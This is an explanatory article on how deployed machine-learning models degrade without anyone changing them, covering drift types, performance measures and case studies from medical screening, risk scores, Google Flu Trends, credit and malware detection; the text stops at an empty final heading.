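# How deployed machine learning systems degrade over time, and whether their operators notice

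## What does it mean for a deployed model to get worse?

A machine learning model is a mathematical function that a computer has fitted to past examples. It turns an input, such as an X-ray image, into a prediction, such as the chance that the patient has cancer. Hospitals, banks and online shops test models before release and then run them for months or years, while patients, customers, equipment and software change. Over that time, a model can come to do its job less well than it did at release, which engineers call degradation. The organisation that runs a deployed model is its operator, whether or not it built the model, and it often has no direct way to see degradation happening.

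*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the learned function from the system around it, which includes the software that prepares the inputs, the servers, the application that uses the prediction and the people who act on it. A fault in any of these can make the results worse even if the model has not changed.

### One model from training to the clinic

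Google's breast-screening AI is a good example to follow because *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) describes both its test on old data and its first weeks on live data. The developers trained it on mammograms from a range of regions, clinics and X-ray machines. It uses four X-ray views of a woman's breasts to produce a score, and a threshold turns that score into a decision about whether to recall her for further tests.

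The researchers tested the system on stored mammograms of 115,973 women whom five British screening services had seen years before, mostly in 2015 and 2016, so they already knew what had happened to each woman. A prediction's label is the true outcome used to check it. Here the label was whether the woman had a cancer diagnosis within 39 months, which covers the three years to her next screening plus three months. The system caught 54% of the cancers and the first human reader caught 44%.

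Such labels take a long time to arrive. Of the 2,001 cancers in the test, doctors found 876 at the original screening. Another 336 came to light between screenings and 789 at the next one. An operator who checked the predictions soon after the original screening would have known about fewer than half of the cancers. The time between a prediction and the arrival of its label is called the label delay. It can vary from case to case, so *Concept Drift and Covariate Shift Detection Ensemble with Lagged Labels* (2020) treats it as a random quantity.

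In late 2023 the team connected the system to two London screening services, where it ran silently, without affecting any woman's care. After about two weeks, the threshold the researchers had set from historical data was clearly wrong. The system would have recalled 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. The final labels were three years away, so the team used the recall rate as a stand-in for accuracy and adjusted the threshold. Recall rates fell to 6.7% and 10%, but the second still missed the team's target of staying within two percentage points of the human reader. Recall rates can show whether a system recalls too many or too few women, but not how many cancers it misses.

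Whether the model had got worse depends on what changed and on which measure one looks at. It gave cancers higher scores than healthy breasts as reliably in London as in the old data, at 0.98 on a scale where 1 is perfect. But an operator using it with that threshold would have called back two or three times as many women as the human readers did.

### Drift and its types

Write X for the inputs and Y for the outcome. The joint distribution P(X,Y) gives the probability of every combination of the two, and it splits into two factors:

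P(X,Y) = P(X) × P(Y|X)

P(X) is the mix of inputs. P(Y|X) is the chance of each outcome for a given input, which a risk model is built to estimate. Drift is any change over time in P(X,Y), the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes, whether or not the model's performance suffers.

*Characterizing Concept Drift* (Webb, Hyde et al., 2015) gives the example of a factory that makes two products, *a* and *b*, in equal numbers, each with a 10% defect rate. Engineers then halve the defect rate of *a* to 5%. The mix of products is the same, but P(Y|X), the probability of a defect given the product, has changed. This change is called concept drift, and a model that still predicts 10% for product *a* is out of date. A change in tax law has the same effect, because a return that counted as compliant last year may not count this year, even if every figure on it is the same.

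Now suppose that customers of the improved factory switch to *b*, so that it makes up four fifths of production. The overall defect rate rises from 7.5% to 9%, though neither product's rate has changed. This is covariate shift, a change in P(X) while P(Y|X) stays fixed. A model with the right rate for each product remains right. Covariate shift does harm when the mix moves towards cases the model learned badly, for instance because it had seen few of them.

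Label shift is defined by splitting the joint distribution the other way, into P(Y) × P(X|Y). The outcome becomes more or less common, so P(Y) changes, but the distribution of inputs for each outcome, P(X|Y), stays the same. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) gives the hypothetical example of a pneumonia model trained in August, when 0.1% of patients have the disease, and still in use during a January outbreak. Pneumonia is more common in January but looks the same on an X-ray.

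Label shift usually changes P(Y|X) as well. If 90% of pneumonia patients cough and 10% of other patients do, a coughing patient has about a 0.9% chance of having pneumonia when 0.1% of all patients have it, and about a 32% chance when 5% do. So label shift is mostly a special case of concept drift, with extra structure that makes it easier to correct.

Researchers use "concept drift" inconsistently. Webb and colleagues and the survey *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020) apply it to any change in P(X,Y). The narrower sense, a change in P(Y|X), is more useful here because it covers only changes that make the learned relationship out of date. The types of drift are harder to tell apart in practice than to define. Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues (2026) caution that a drop in performance does not show which type of drift caused it. Their paper, *Identifying and understanding significant change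 due to drift when assessing AI models*, reports the consensus of an expert group convened by the UK medicines regulator.

### Measures that can part ways

*Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) defines a model as degraded when a chosen performance measure *m* is lower on recent labelled data than on the original validation data by more than a chosen margin δ. Whether a model counts as degraded therefore depends heavily on the choice of *m*.

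Discrimination is how well a model ranks cases that have the outcome above cases that do not. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen case with the outcome gets a higher score than a randomly chosen case without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. Calibration is how closely the predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about 30% of the patients with a predicted risk of 30% go on to have the outcome.

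Other measures apply once a threshold has turned scores into decisions. The true positive rate, or sensitivity, is the share of cases with the outcome that the model flags. The false positive rate is the share of cases without the outcome that it flags. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged cases that have the outcome, and it can be low even when the false positive rate is low. In the test of Google's system, the false positive rate was under 6%, but because few women have cancer, only about 14% of those it flagged had it.

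A small example shows how far these measures can diverge. A model sorts 1,000 patients into two groups of 500 and predicts a risk of 10% for one and 30% for the other. Both figures are correct at release, but treatment then improves and the true risks fall to 5% and 15%. Doctors intervene whenever the predicted risk is at least 20%.

| Measure | At release | After treatment improves |
|---|---|---|
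| Average predicted risk | 20% | 20% |
| Observed frequency of the outcome | 20% | 10% |
| AUROC | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| True positive rate | 75% | 75% |
| False positive rate | 44% | 47% |
| Positive predictive value | 30% | 15% |

The second group is still at higher risk than the first, so the ranking is intact and AUROC hardly moves. But every probability is now double the true risk. If the doctors chose 20% because the intervention does more harm than good below that level, nobody in the example should receive the intervention any longer, and 500 people still do. An operator who tracked only AUROC would see almost no change, because AUROC depends only on how the model ranks people. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) points out that dividing every probability from an ovarian cancer model by 100 would leave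 its AUROC unchanged.

### Four situations that look alike

Something very close to the worked example happened in heart surgery. EuroSCORE is a statistical model that estimates a patient's risk of dying in hospital after a heart operation. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes its performance on 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. Observed mortality fell from 4.1% to 2.8%, while the average predicted risk rose from 5.6% to 7.6%. The predictions went from about 1.4 times too high to 2.7 times too high, but AUROC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85 with no systematic decline. Among patients in their eighties, according to *Cardiac surgery in older patients*, deaths halved over a 15-year period while the average EuroSCORE remained high. EuroSCORE's predictions got worse even though the model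 itself didn't change, but part of the error was already present in 2001.

Some models perform poorly at a site from the day they are deployed. *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance* (de Vries et al., 2023) reports a test of a commercial breast-screening AI on three years of stored mammograms from a Scottish service. At the vendor's preset threshold, the AI would have recalled 47.7% of the women, while the service had recalled 5.0%. The AUROC was high, at 0.95, but the vendor had never evaluated the product on that model of X-ray machine. Performance had not declined, so an alarm that compares each month with the month before would never have gone off. Only a test on local data before release could have caught the problem.

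The AI also failed in a different way on the same mammograms. With a threshold fitted to the site, its monthly recall rate was between 8.3% and 13.2%, until it jumped to between 23.8% and 38.6%, on different dates for different X-ray units. De Vries and colleagues found from the technical data stored with the images that each jump followed a software upgrade on that unit. The AI was the same version throughout, and the upgrade did not impair the human readers. A change to the surrounding software had made the AI's results worse, much as an update to a language model service can break an application built on it. Setting a separate threshold for each version of the X-ray software fixed the problem. Rotalinti and colleagues class the episode as covariate drift, but the term fits only loosely, because the women were no different and the same pattern of pixels may no longer mean the same thing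 after a change in image processing.

Some apparent declines come only from a change in how performance is measured. Google's system caught 91% of cancers when Kelly and colleagues counted only those that doctors found at the screening itself, and 54% when they added the cancers that appeared over the next 39 months. The model and the mammograms were the same in both calculations. If an operator reported the first figure early and the second three years later, the system would seem to have got much worse.

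A change in the patients can also make a model appear to have got worse when it hasn't. If the earlier model's predictions of 10% and 30% remain correct but the low-risk group grows to 900 of 1,000 patients, AUROC drops from 0.66 to 0.59, because patients with similar risks are harder to rank. Van Calster and colleagues cite a study of 104 cardiovascular models whose median AUROC fell from 0.76 in the data used to develop them to 0.64 in new data. Greater similarity among the new patients accounted for roughly a third of the fall. The study compared datasets rather than time periods, but the same arithmetic applies. A model can also look wrong because its warnings led to treatment that prevented the predicted outcome.

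Whether a model has got worse can depend on the baseline. Google's system in London used a threshold tuned on data from 2016. By 2023 its performance had declined relative to that data, but it was already poor on its first day of live use. Kelly and colleagues attribute the mismatch to newer X-ray machines, human readers who had become more selective, and a different mix of cases.

### Why no error message appears

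Ordinary software often stops and logs an error when a file is missing or a value is impossible. A model performs the same arithmetic whether its answer is right or wrong, so it can predict a risk of 7.6% in a year when the true figure is 2.8% without triggering an error. Naveed and colleagues note that a system can stay available and return technically valid responses while its predictions deteriorate.

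An operator can thoroughly check that a system's infrastructure keeps running without ever checking that the system still works as intended. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US standards agency NIST on expert workshops and a literature review, treats these as separate tasks. The usual monitoring tools track error rates, response times and whether the service is up. According to *Evaluation Blindness* (2026), all of these measure whether a response came, not whether it was any good.

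Checking whether a model's answers are right requires labels, which arrive late. Drawing on focus groups with 37 practitioners, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2025) note in *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* that teams often lack timely labels, so they can see their data drift without knowing whether the drift does any harm. Neither the size of a change nor its source is enough to establish whether it is harmful.

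*Evaluation Blindness* reports that 53% of the publicly reported AI incidents that could be verified were silent failures. The true share is probably higher, since a silent failure can be counted only after somebody finds it.

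## How much accuracy do models lose, and how quickly?

There is no general rate at which machine learning models decline. In studies that followed models over several years, some lost nothing and others lost half their score. The often-quoted figure that 91% of models degrade over time comes from simulations in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (Vela, Sharp and colleagues, 2022).

### Where the 91% figure comes from

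Vela and colleagues tested each of four standard types of model (a penalised linear regression, a random forest, gradient-boosted decision trees and a neural network) on 32 datasets. The datasets covered departure delays at US airports (15 datasets), closing stock prices (11), waiting times at outpatient clinics (4), and temperature and humidity in Basel (2). Every model predicted a number, such as the next day's temperature.

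No operator was running any of these models. The researchers imitated deployment in 20,000 simulated runs. For each run they picked a random date t0, trained a model on the year of data before it, and tested the model on data from dT days later, without retraining it in between. They measured the mean squared error (MSE), which is the average of the squared gaps between predictions and outcomes, and divided the later error by the error at training time:

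E(dT) = MSE(t0 + dT) / MSE(t0)

A model with a ratio of 1 is as accurate as it was when new. At a ratio of 2, its squared error has doubled and its typical error is about 41% larger. The models initially explained 70% to 90% of the variation in the outcome. If the outcome still varied as much as before, a doubled squared error would reduce the share a model explained from 80% to 60%.

Some models' errors grew gradually, no faster than linearly. Others stayed low for a long time and then rose abruptly. One neural network was accurate for about a year before its error jumped, while a linear regression on the same dataset stayed accurate throughout. In other cases, the median error could stay fairly low while the gap between the better and worse runs widened, so an operator who tracked only the median would have missed that the predictions were becoming less reliable. Some errors also rose and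 fell in a yearly cycle, even for airports and clinics whose raw data had no visible seasonal pattern.

Vela and colleagues saw degradation in 91% of 128 combinations of model and dataset, but they don't state how much the error had to rise to count. The only threshold in the paper is a doubling of squared error, which they apply to just two example datasets to plot how likely a model is to remain accurate as it ages. Their chart of gradual degradation includes two models whose errors "remain virtually unchanged for several years", and it is unclear whether those count towards the 91%. If any upward trend was enough, most of the losses could be too small for an operator to care about. They could also be large, since the paper doesn't break the results down by pattern or by size.

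The share of deployed systems that degrade could be higher or lower than the 91% of combinations that did here, and this experiment can't show which. Airports and stocks make up 26 of the 32 datasets. The airports share airlines and weather systems, the stocks share a market, and each dataset appears four times, once per type of model, so there are far fewer than 128 independent cases. All of the tasks involve predicting a number from dated records, and none involves images or language. The simulated operators never retrained their models, though many real operators do. On the other hand, the experiment excluded datasets with abrupt changes or gaps, which probably do the most damage in practice. Its more useful result is that two models trained on the same data can age very differently.

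### A risk score for five million veterans

The US Veterans Health Administration uses the Care Assessment Needs score to estimate each primary care patient's chance of going into hospital or dying within 90 days. The score ranks patients by percentile, and several of the agency's programmes treat the top tenth as high-risk. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025) examined 27.8 million scores for 7.2 million veterans, comparing each patient's December score from 2016 to 2020 with outcomes up to the following March.

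None of six performance measures changed significantly from 2016 to 2018. By 2020, the positive predictive value had fallen from 18.3% to 14.3%. The false positive rate had risen only from 8.5% to 8.8%, but with more than five million patients, that meant an estimated 18,288 more false positives, on top of roughly 450,000. The true positive rate was about 48% and overall accuracy was 89.9% in both years. AUROC was also stable, although the predicted probabilities became less reliable for the patients at highest risk.

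Most of the fall in positive predictive value is a consequence of the outcome becoming rarer. The following calculation is not in the paper, but it uses the rates in the paper's table. In 2016, 3.76% of patients went into hospital or died. The score correctly flagged 1.82% of all patients and wrongly flagged 8.17%, which gives a true positive rate of 1.82/3.76, or 48.4%, and a false positive rate of 8.17/96.24, or 8.49%. By 2020 only 2.97% of patients had the outcome. With both rates held at their 2016 values, the positive predictive value becomes:

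(0.484 × 2.97) / (0.484 × 2.97 + 0.0849 × 97.03) = 1.44 / (1.44 + 8.24) ≈ 14.9%

So the outcome's lower frequency accounts for about 3.4 of the 4 points lost, even if the score separates patients as well as before.

Nearly all of the rest comes from the fixed quota, because the score flags the top tenth of patients regardless of how many are in danger. If it still catches 48.4% of the outcomes, 1.44% of all patients are true positives and another 8.55% are false positives. That gives a positive predictive value of 14.4% and a false positive rate of 8.8%, almost exactly what Kolla and colleagues observed. By this calculation, about 17,000 of the 18,288 extra false positives would have appeared even if the score had ranked patients as well as before.

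In one of their experiments, they retrained the score on 2016 data without the inputs that had shifted most or mattered most, and the decline was no smaller. Some inputs may still have contributed, but this result is also consistent with a change in the outcome rate causing most of the decline.

The decline still affects people who use the list. The agency tracks how many high-risk veterans receive palliative care. Among flagged patients who had a palliative care visit, the share who were false positives rose from 61.2% in 2018 to 69.1% in 2020. But the remedy differs from that for a model whose ranking has decayed. Recalibration would correct the probabilities without changing the order of the patients, so the top tenth would contain the same people. Flagging fewer patients would help more. The reason the outcome became rarer also matters. If veterans stayed away from hospitals during the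 pandemic although they were just as ill, the label became a worse measure of need, and some of the "false positives" needed care.

The version under study went live in January 2019, and the researchers recomputed the earlier scores, so the stable years all came before deployment. The positive predictive value was 18.4% for the December 2018 scores, 15.7% for December 2019 and 14.3% for December 2020. About two thirds of the drop had therefore happened in the 2019 group, whose outcome window closed in March 2020. Kolla and colleagues associate the decline with the Covid-19 pandemic, but only the last weeks of that window could overlap with the pandemic's effect on US hospitals. None of their three comparison periods isolates the change from 2018 to 2019, and they do not explain why the outcome rate fell from 3.89% to 3.13% between those years.

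### Credit, sales, fraud and malware

Credit-risk models can also keep ranking borrowers equally well while their predicted probabilities become less accurate. Shoeibi, Shabanpour and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction*, trained three types of model on 134,804 loans that the online lender LendingClub issued in 2013 and tested them on 293,057 loans from 2016. AUROC did not fall for any of the three. But 23.3% of the 2016 loans ended in default, against 15.6% of the 2013 loans, and the predicted probabilities were off by 7 to 8 percentage points on average. Applying the same adjustment to every score removed 64% to 93% of that error. New models trained on 2016 loans ranked borrowers hardly any better than the old ones, improving AUROC by at most 0.016.

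Some of the rise in defaults may be an artefact, because the dataset omits loans still unresolved when its records ended. The ranking result is also limited, because these models had AUROCs of around 0.65 and so had little ranking ability to lose. In addition, when Shoeibi and colleagues planted artificial changes in the data, their tests responded clearly only to the largest ones.

Rahman and Tabassum (2026), in *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, found a worse result on what seem to be records from the same lender. They trained a model on loans from before 2010 and never updated it. Its AUROC averaged 0.608 over the years 2010 to 2018, while a model that they retrained every year averaged 0.661. The gap doesn't measure how much the frozen model declined, because that model had learned from only two and a half years of loans, dating from the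 financial crisis, and may have ranked later borrowers poorly from the start. Its AUROC did fall after 2012 on their charts, so some of the gap probably reflects real decline.

Retail forecasting models may lose little accuracy between retrainings. Zanotti (2025), in *On the retraining frequency of global forecasting models*, tested ten forecasting models on two large sets of sales records and found that they stayed about as accurate when retrained less often.

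Studies of rarer events, such as fraud, often report the F1 score, the harmonic mean of the true positive rate and the positive predictive value. It is high only when a model catches most cases and raises few false alarms. Because it includes positive predictive value, F1 can fall when the event becomes rarer, as the veterans' score did. *From Network Experience to Subscriber Retention* describes a model that predicts which mobile phone customers will leave.

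In a 2026 paper, a model's F1 score fell within two monthly steps to below the target the researchers had set. Its positive predictive value dropped sharply while its true positive rate barely changed, and input drift indicators did not explain the drop.

In fraud detection, the loss depends heavily on the model. *A Regulatory Governance Framework for AI-Driven Financial Fraud Detection in U.S. Banking* (2026) compares two models on the same public dataset of online payments. Gradient-boosted trees lost 0.002 in AUROC on later transactions, while a recurrent neural network, which reads transactions as a sequence, lost 0.063. The network scored higher than the trees on data from the training period but lower on later transactions, so an operator who chose between them using only the earlier data would have picked the wrong model.

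*Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026) reports a larger relative loss for an anomaly detector, which flags transactions that look unusual. Its F1 score fell from 0.27 to 0.20 over four successive periods. The fraud rate also fell, from 3.49% to 3.13%, but a drop of about a tenth is too small to explain the loss of about a quarter of the F1 score. Retrained versions scored 6% to 10% higher than the frozen one but also declined, so an out-of-date model explains only part of the loss.

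The steepest losses are in malware detection. *LAMDA* (Haque, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) collected about a million Android apps from 2013 to 2025 and trained detectors on the first two years. The best detector's F1 score was 97.5% on apps from those years, 59.5% on apps from 2016 and 2017, and 47.2% on apps from 2018 onwards. It missed 64% of the malware in the last group, up from under 2% in the first. *LAMDA* also repeated the test on an older collection, API Graph, where the same type of detector lost 19 points in the first year and then levelled off.

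Regular updates don't always prevent such losses. *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro, 2025) tested ten Android malware detectors that received 400 newly labelled apps every month. On apps from July 2022 to December 2024, every detector still lost between 0.8 and 1.6 points of F1 a month, which would add up to between 24 and 48 points over the period. But for some of the same methods, F1 was roughly flat on two older datasets, including API Graph, and mostly rose on a third. A rate of decline measured on one malware dataset evidently doesn't apply to another, even for the same methods.

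*AsmRAG* (2026) reports a smaller loss for Windows malware detection, where a widely used baseline dropped about four points of F1 over roughly 18 months. The table lists the results for frozen models. Because the measures differ, it shows the direction and rough size of each change but does not rank the fields.

| Task and source | Model | Period | Measure | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan default, Shoeibi and colleagues | Boosted trees | 2013 to 2016 | AUROC | 0.652 to 0.659 |
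| Payment fraud, *A Regulatory Governance Framework for AI-Driven Financial Fraud Detection in U.S. Banking* | Boosted trees | Later transactions | AUROC | 0.902 to 0.900 |
| Payment fraud, same source | Recurrent network | Later transactions | AUROC | 0.921 to 0.858 |
| Hospitalisation or death, Kolla and colleagues | Logistic regression | 2016 to 2020 | Positive predictive value | 18.3% to 14.3% |
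| Windows malware, *AsmRAG* | EMBER baseline | 2023 to 2024 | F1 | 0.948 to 0.905 |
| Android malware (API Graph), Haque and colleagues | Boosted trees | 2013 to 2015–2018 | F1 | 0.860 to 0.682 |
| Android malware (LAMDA), Haque and colleagues | Boosted trees | 2013–2014 to 2018–2025 | F1 | 0.975 to 0.472 |

### What separates fast decline from slow

Malware authors rewrite their programs to evade detection, while few patients or borrowers try to defeat the model that scores them. The errors in Haque and colleagues' experiment fit this account. As the detector missed more malware, its false positive rate fell from 2.7% to 1.3%, which suggests that the malware changed while harmless apps remained recognisable. However, a detector that raised fewer alarms of every kind would produce the same numbers. Some malware reaches its controllers through machine-generated web addresses, and detectors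 of these addresses also age fast. In *DRIFT* (2026), models trained on 2023 data began with fairly low error rates but degraded rapidly within one or two years.

How much accuracy a model loses also depends on the patterns it relies on. In *Drift Happens*, Holzinger and Colletti (2026) trained a range of neural networks on data up to successive cutoff dates and tested them on later periods. One task was to tell male from female pupils in US high-school yearbook portraits from 1905 to 2013. Convolutional networks, which pick up small details wherever they occur in an image, correctly classified about 93% of portraits from the period they had trained on and 79% of later ones. The accuracy of a simple network with no built-in handling of image layout fell only from 69% to 62%.

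Holzinger and Colletti think the details that best separate the groups in one period are also the first to go out of date, as hairstyles, clothing and image quality change. They acknowledge they haven't isolated the details responsible, and their maps of the most influential pixels highlight the eyes. Among models predicting star ratings from Amazon reviews, those that fitted the training period best again lost the most. The recurrent network for payment fraud showed the same pattern.

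They conclude that operators choosing a model should consider the time between retrainings as well as its accuracy at release. That is sensible advice, but a model that declines quickly can still be the more accurate choice. On later portraits, the convolutional networks were still about 17 points more accurate than the simple model, which caught up only on the portraits furthest in time from the training data. An operator who chose the slowest-declining model would have had worse predictions for most of the time it was in use.

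Models degraded less when sorting research papers into subject categories. Most began with an AUROC of 97% to 98% and lost only about three points on later papers. Subject categories are fairly stable, but the test also gave the models some information from later years. The text models started from the word representations of RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, so a simulated 2005 model already had access to vocabulary from the years it was tested on.

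A model's age alone is a poor predictor of when it will lose accuracy. The detectors in Haque and colleagues' experiment got much worse between 2016 and 2017, partly recovered on apps from 2019 to 2022, and dropped again between 2023 and 2024. A straight line through the first and last years would have been badly wrong for most of the years in between. The yearly swings probably overstate how much the detectors' ability changed, because the collection contains relatively little malware from 2017 and from 2023 onwards, which lowers F1 in those years. But the high average share of missed malware does not depend on the proportion of malware in the collection, and the detectors recovered without any retraining.

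## What causes a model to decline when nobody has changed it?

A frozen model gets worse because something around it changes: the people it scores, their behaviour, the way staff record data, or the software that delivers the data. Operators need to know which of these has happened, because a new version of the model won't repair a broken data feed.

### Search habits and Google Flu Trends

EuroSCORE's predictions went out of date over a decade as heart surgery became steadily safer. Google Flu Trends went wrong faster, and Google's own products may have been partly responsible. It estimated what share of US doctor visits were for flu-like illness from the frequency of certain Google searches. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) already published that figure, but about two weeks late, so Google built its model to predict it before it came out.

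According to *The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014), the developers of Google Flu Trends looked through 50 million search terms for the ones that best fitted just 1,152 data points. With so many candidates, some terms will match past flu seasons by chance, or because people also search for them in winter. The developers removed some of these by hand, including searches about high school basketball. The first version missed the 2009 swine flu pandemic, which came outside the usual season. Google revised the model that year and left it essentially unchanged until October 2013.

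Google Flu Trends' estimates were too high in 100 of 108 weeks from August 2011 to September 2013. They overshot by more than 50% in the 2011–2012 season, and in February 2013 *Nature* reported that they were more than double the CDC's figure. Their average error over the test period was about one and a half times that of a simple forecast based on older CDC data and the time of year.

The usual explanation for the model's overestimates was that alarming news coverage had made healthy people search for flu. Lazer and colleagues accept that this may have contributed in 2012–2013, but argue that it can't explain two years of overestimates and that the model had withstood earlier scares. They think changes to Google's search engine are a more likely cause. In June 2011 Google reported that it had begun to suggest additional search terms, so someone who looked up flu might go on to search for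 treatments. In February 2012 it reported showing possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as fever and cough. Both changes could produce more flu-related searches for the same amount of flu. This is a form of concept drift, because the same volume of searches would then indicate less flu than it did when Google fitted the model.

The evidence for this account is circumstantial. Searches for flu treatments, and for how to tell flu from a cold, rose and fell with the model's errors. But Google never published the 45 terms in the model, so Lazer and colleagues had to work from a public tool that covered only national data. The search suggestions came two months before the long run of overestimates, which fits the account, but the diagnoses came six months after it started and can at most have made it worse. Even before these changes, a 2010 study had found the model little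 better than a simple projection from the CDC's delayed figures.

### The arrival of Covid-19

Many US hospitals use the Epic Sepsis Model, made by the medical records company Epic, to warn staff about patients who may have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted the model's alerts as Covid-19 arrived, with at most one alert per patient per day. They compared the week that began three weeks before a hospital's first Covid-19 case with the week that began three weeks after it. Alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363 a day, although the number of patients fell by 35%, from 10,159 to 6,634. The share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%.

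Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, which kept many of the healthier patients away. That alone would raise the share of patients who triggered alerts. But even if the cancellations removed only patients who would never have triggered one, the original 953 alerts among the remaining 6,634 patients would come to 14%, so the cancellations explain less than half of the rise. The rest came from 410 additional alerts a day.

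Those alerts don't show that the model had become less accurate. Wong and colleagues did not check them against outcomes, and Covid-19 itself causes sepsis. Shappell, Klompas and colleagues (2023), in *Use of Electronic Clinical Data to Track Incidence and Mortality*, found Covid-related sepsis in 28.2% of admissions with the virus at five Massachusetts hospitals between March 2020 and November 2022. Many of the extra alerts could therefore have been correct but still unhelpful, because hospitals had designed their response around bacterial sepsis and staff were already overstretched. At the University of Michigan, nurses reported getting too many alerts, and the hospital paused them in April 2020, less than four weeks after its first Covid-19 admission.

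A model that a hospital had retrained on the first wave might soon have become inaccurate too. In Shappell and colleagues' study, mortality among patients with Covid-related sepsis fell from 33.4% in the first quarter to 14.9% in the last. A model trained on the earliest patients would probably have predicted far too many deaths by the end.

### Missing and late data in a Russian hospital system

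The data that reach a model can change even when the patients do not. If nurses start to enter vital signs an hour later, the model works from older readings. *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) tracks four clinical systems at a large Russian healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months after release, during which the organisation did not change the models, their input definitions or their thresholds.

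System A predicted which inpatients would move to intensive care within 24 hours, and System B predicted sepsis. System C supported diagnosis in outpatient clinics. System D used measurements from CT and MR scans to predict a bad outcome within 30 days.

Kopanitsa measured calibration by fitting a line between the predicted and observed risks on the log-odds scale. A perfectly calibrated model has a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too spread out. At a slope of 0.71, if two patients' predicted odds differ tenfold, their actual odds differ only about fivefold. The table gives each measure before release, in the first six months of use, and after that.

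| System | AUROC | Calibration slope | Calibration intercept |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (intensive care) | 0.82, 0.81, 0.78 | 1.01, 0.88, 0.71 | 0.02, −0.18, −0.36 |
| B (sepsis) | 0.80, 0.79, 0.75 | 0.99, 0.86, 0.69 | 0.01, −0.21, −0.41 |
| C (diagnosis) | 0.84, 0.83, 0.82 | 1.02, 0.93, 0.85 | −0.01, −0.09, −0.17 |
| D (scans) | 0.86, 0.83, 0.79 | 1.03, 0.95, 0.89 | 0.00, −0.08, −0.19 |

In Systems A and B, calibration clearly declined before discrimination did. In the first six months, AUROC fell by only 0.01, which is within the margin of error, while the calibration slope fell by 0.13. System D fits this pattern less well. Its AUROC fell by 0.03 in the first six months and by 0.07 overall, the largest drop of the four systems, while its calibration slope fell the least.

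The paper doesn't specify how it estimated the intercept, so it isn't clear whether the predictions were too high or too low on average. A negative intercept means they were too high if the analyst held the slope at 1. If the analyst estimated the intercept and slope together, the same numbers can mean the predictions were too low for patients at low risk.

Kopanitsa then examined which changes accompanied the fall in the calibration slope. When the share of missing inputs rose by one standard deviation, the slope fell by 0.42 standard deviations in System A, 0.38 in B, 0.24 in C and 0.21 in D. Late data had a similar association with the slope in every system except C. The corresponding figures for patient demographics were between 0.03 and 0.06, too small to distinguish from zero. Changes in how common the outcome was had a modest association with the slope in Systems A and B. The results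 changed little when Kopanitsa left out each system in turn. Measures of the data supply explained an extra 21% to 28% of the variation in the slope, and measures of the population explained an extra 5% to 7%.

In Systems A and B, missing data increased most for recent vital signs, laboratory results still pending when the model ran, and form fields staff had not yet filled in. The models kept producing risk scores, but from less current information. Losing this information would weaken a model's ranking as well as its calibration, so it may also have caused the later fall in AUROC.

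These results are plausible, but they rest on one author's analysis of four anonymised systems at one organisation, and outsiders can't check what changed on the wards. Kopanitsa does not claim that the associations are causal. If the regressions used monthly figures, as the main charts do, each system supplied only about two dozen data points. Two unrelated things that both worsen over time will also tend to correlate, although the pooled analysis adjusts for a steady trend. Changes in the patients could look less important than they were, because it is harder to measure how ill a population is than to count missing fields. For the veterans' risk score, a change in how common the outcome was explained most of the fall in positive predictive value, so missing data can't be the main cause everywhere.

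### Faults in the surrounding software

Inputs can also go missing because a program has failed. *How ML Breaks* (Papasian and Underwood, 2020) reviewed records of outages over about 15 years in one of Google's largest and oldest machine learning pipelines. A pipeline is a chain of programs that collects data, trains models on it and delivers them to the servers that make predictions. Most of the outages, 60 of 96 according to the Stanford course notes *data distribution shifts and monitoring* (2022), were not specific to machine learning. Typical causes were scheduler errors and programs that joined data from different sources incorrectly.

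*Demystifying ML in Production* (McGlohon, 2021), a talk by another Google engineer, gives different figures for the same review, with 30% of the failures inherent to machine learning and 40% to distributed systems, in which many computers have to work together. The course notes imply that machine learning caused 36 of 96 failures, or 37.5%, so the two summaries evidently classify some failures differently. In both, machine learning itself caused a minority of the failures.

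An ordinary software fault can look like gradual drift. If a pipeline that regularly retrains a model stalls, the last version stays in service and its predictions slowly get worse as the world changes. Underwood (2021), in *SRE for ML*, writes that once models are stable, their quality problems often come from stalled pipelines, a shortage of computing resources or wrong server settings. The course notes add, without giving a figure, that much of what looks like drift on a monitoring dashboard is really an internal error. Engineers may have filled in missing values wrongly or deployed the wrong version of the model, or the live system may calculate an input differently from the training system.

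Google's review doesn't show how much degradation comes from ordinary software either, because it counted outages, which people notice, and not silent losses of accuracy. The true share could be well above or below 60%, and one pipeline at Google may not resemble a hospital's. Still, an operator should check the data feed before retraining, since a model trained on faulty data will learn the fault.

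### Dividing a loss between its causes

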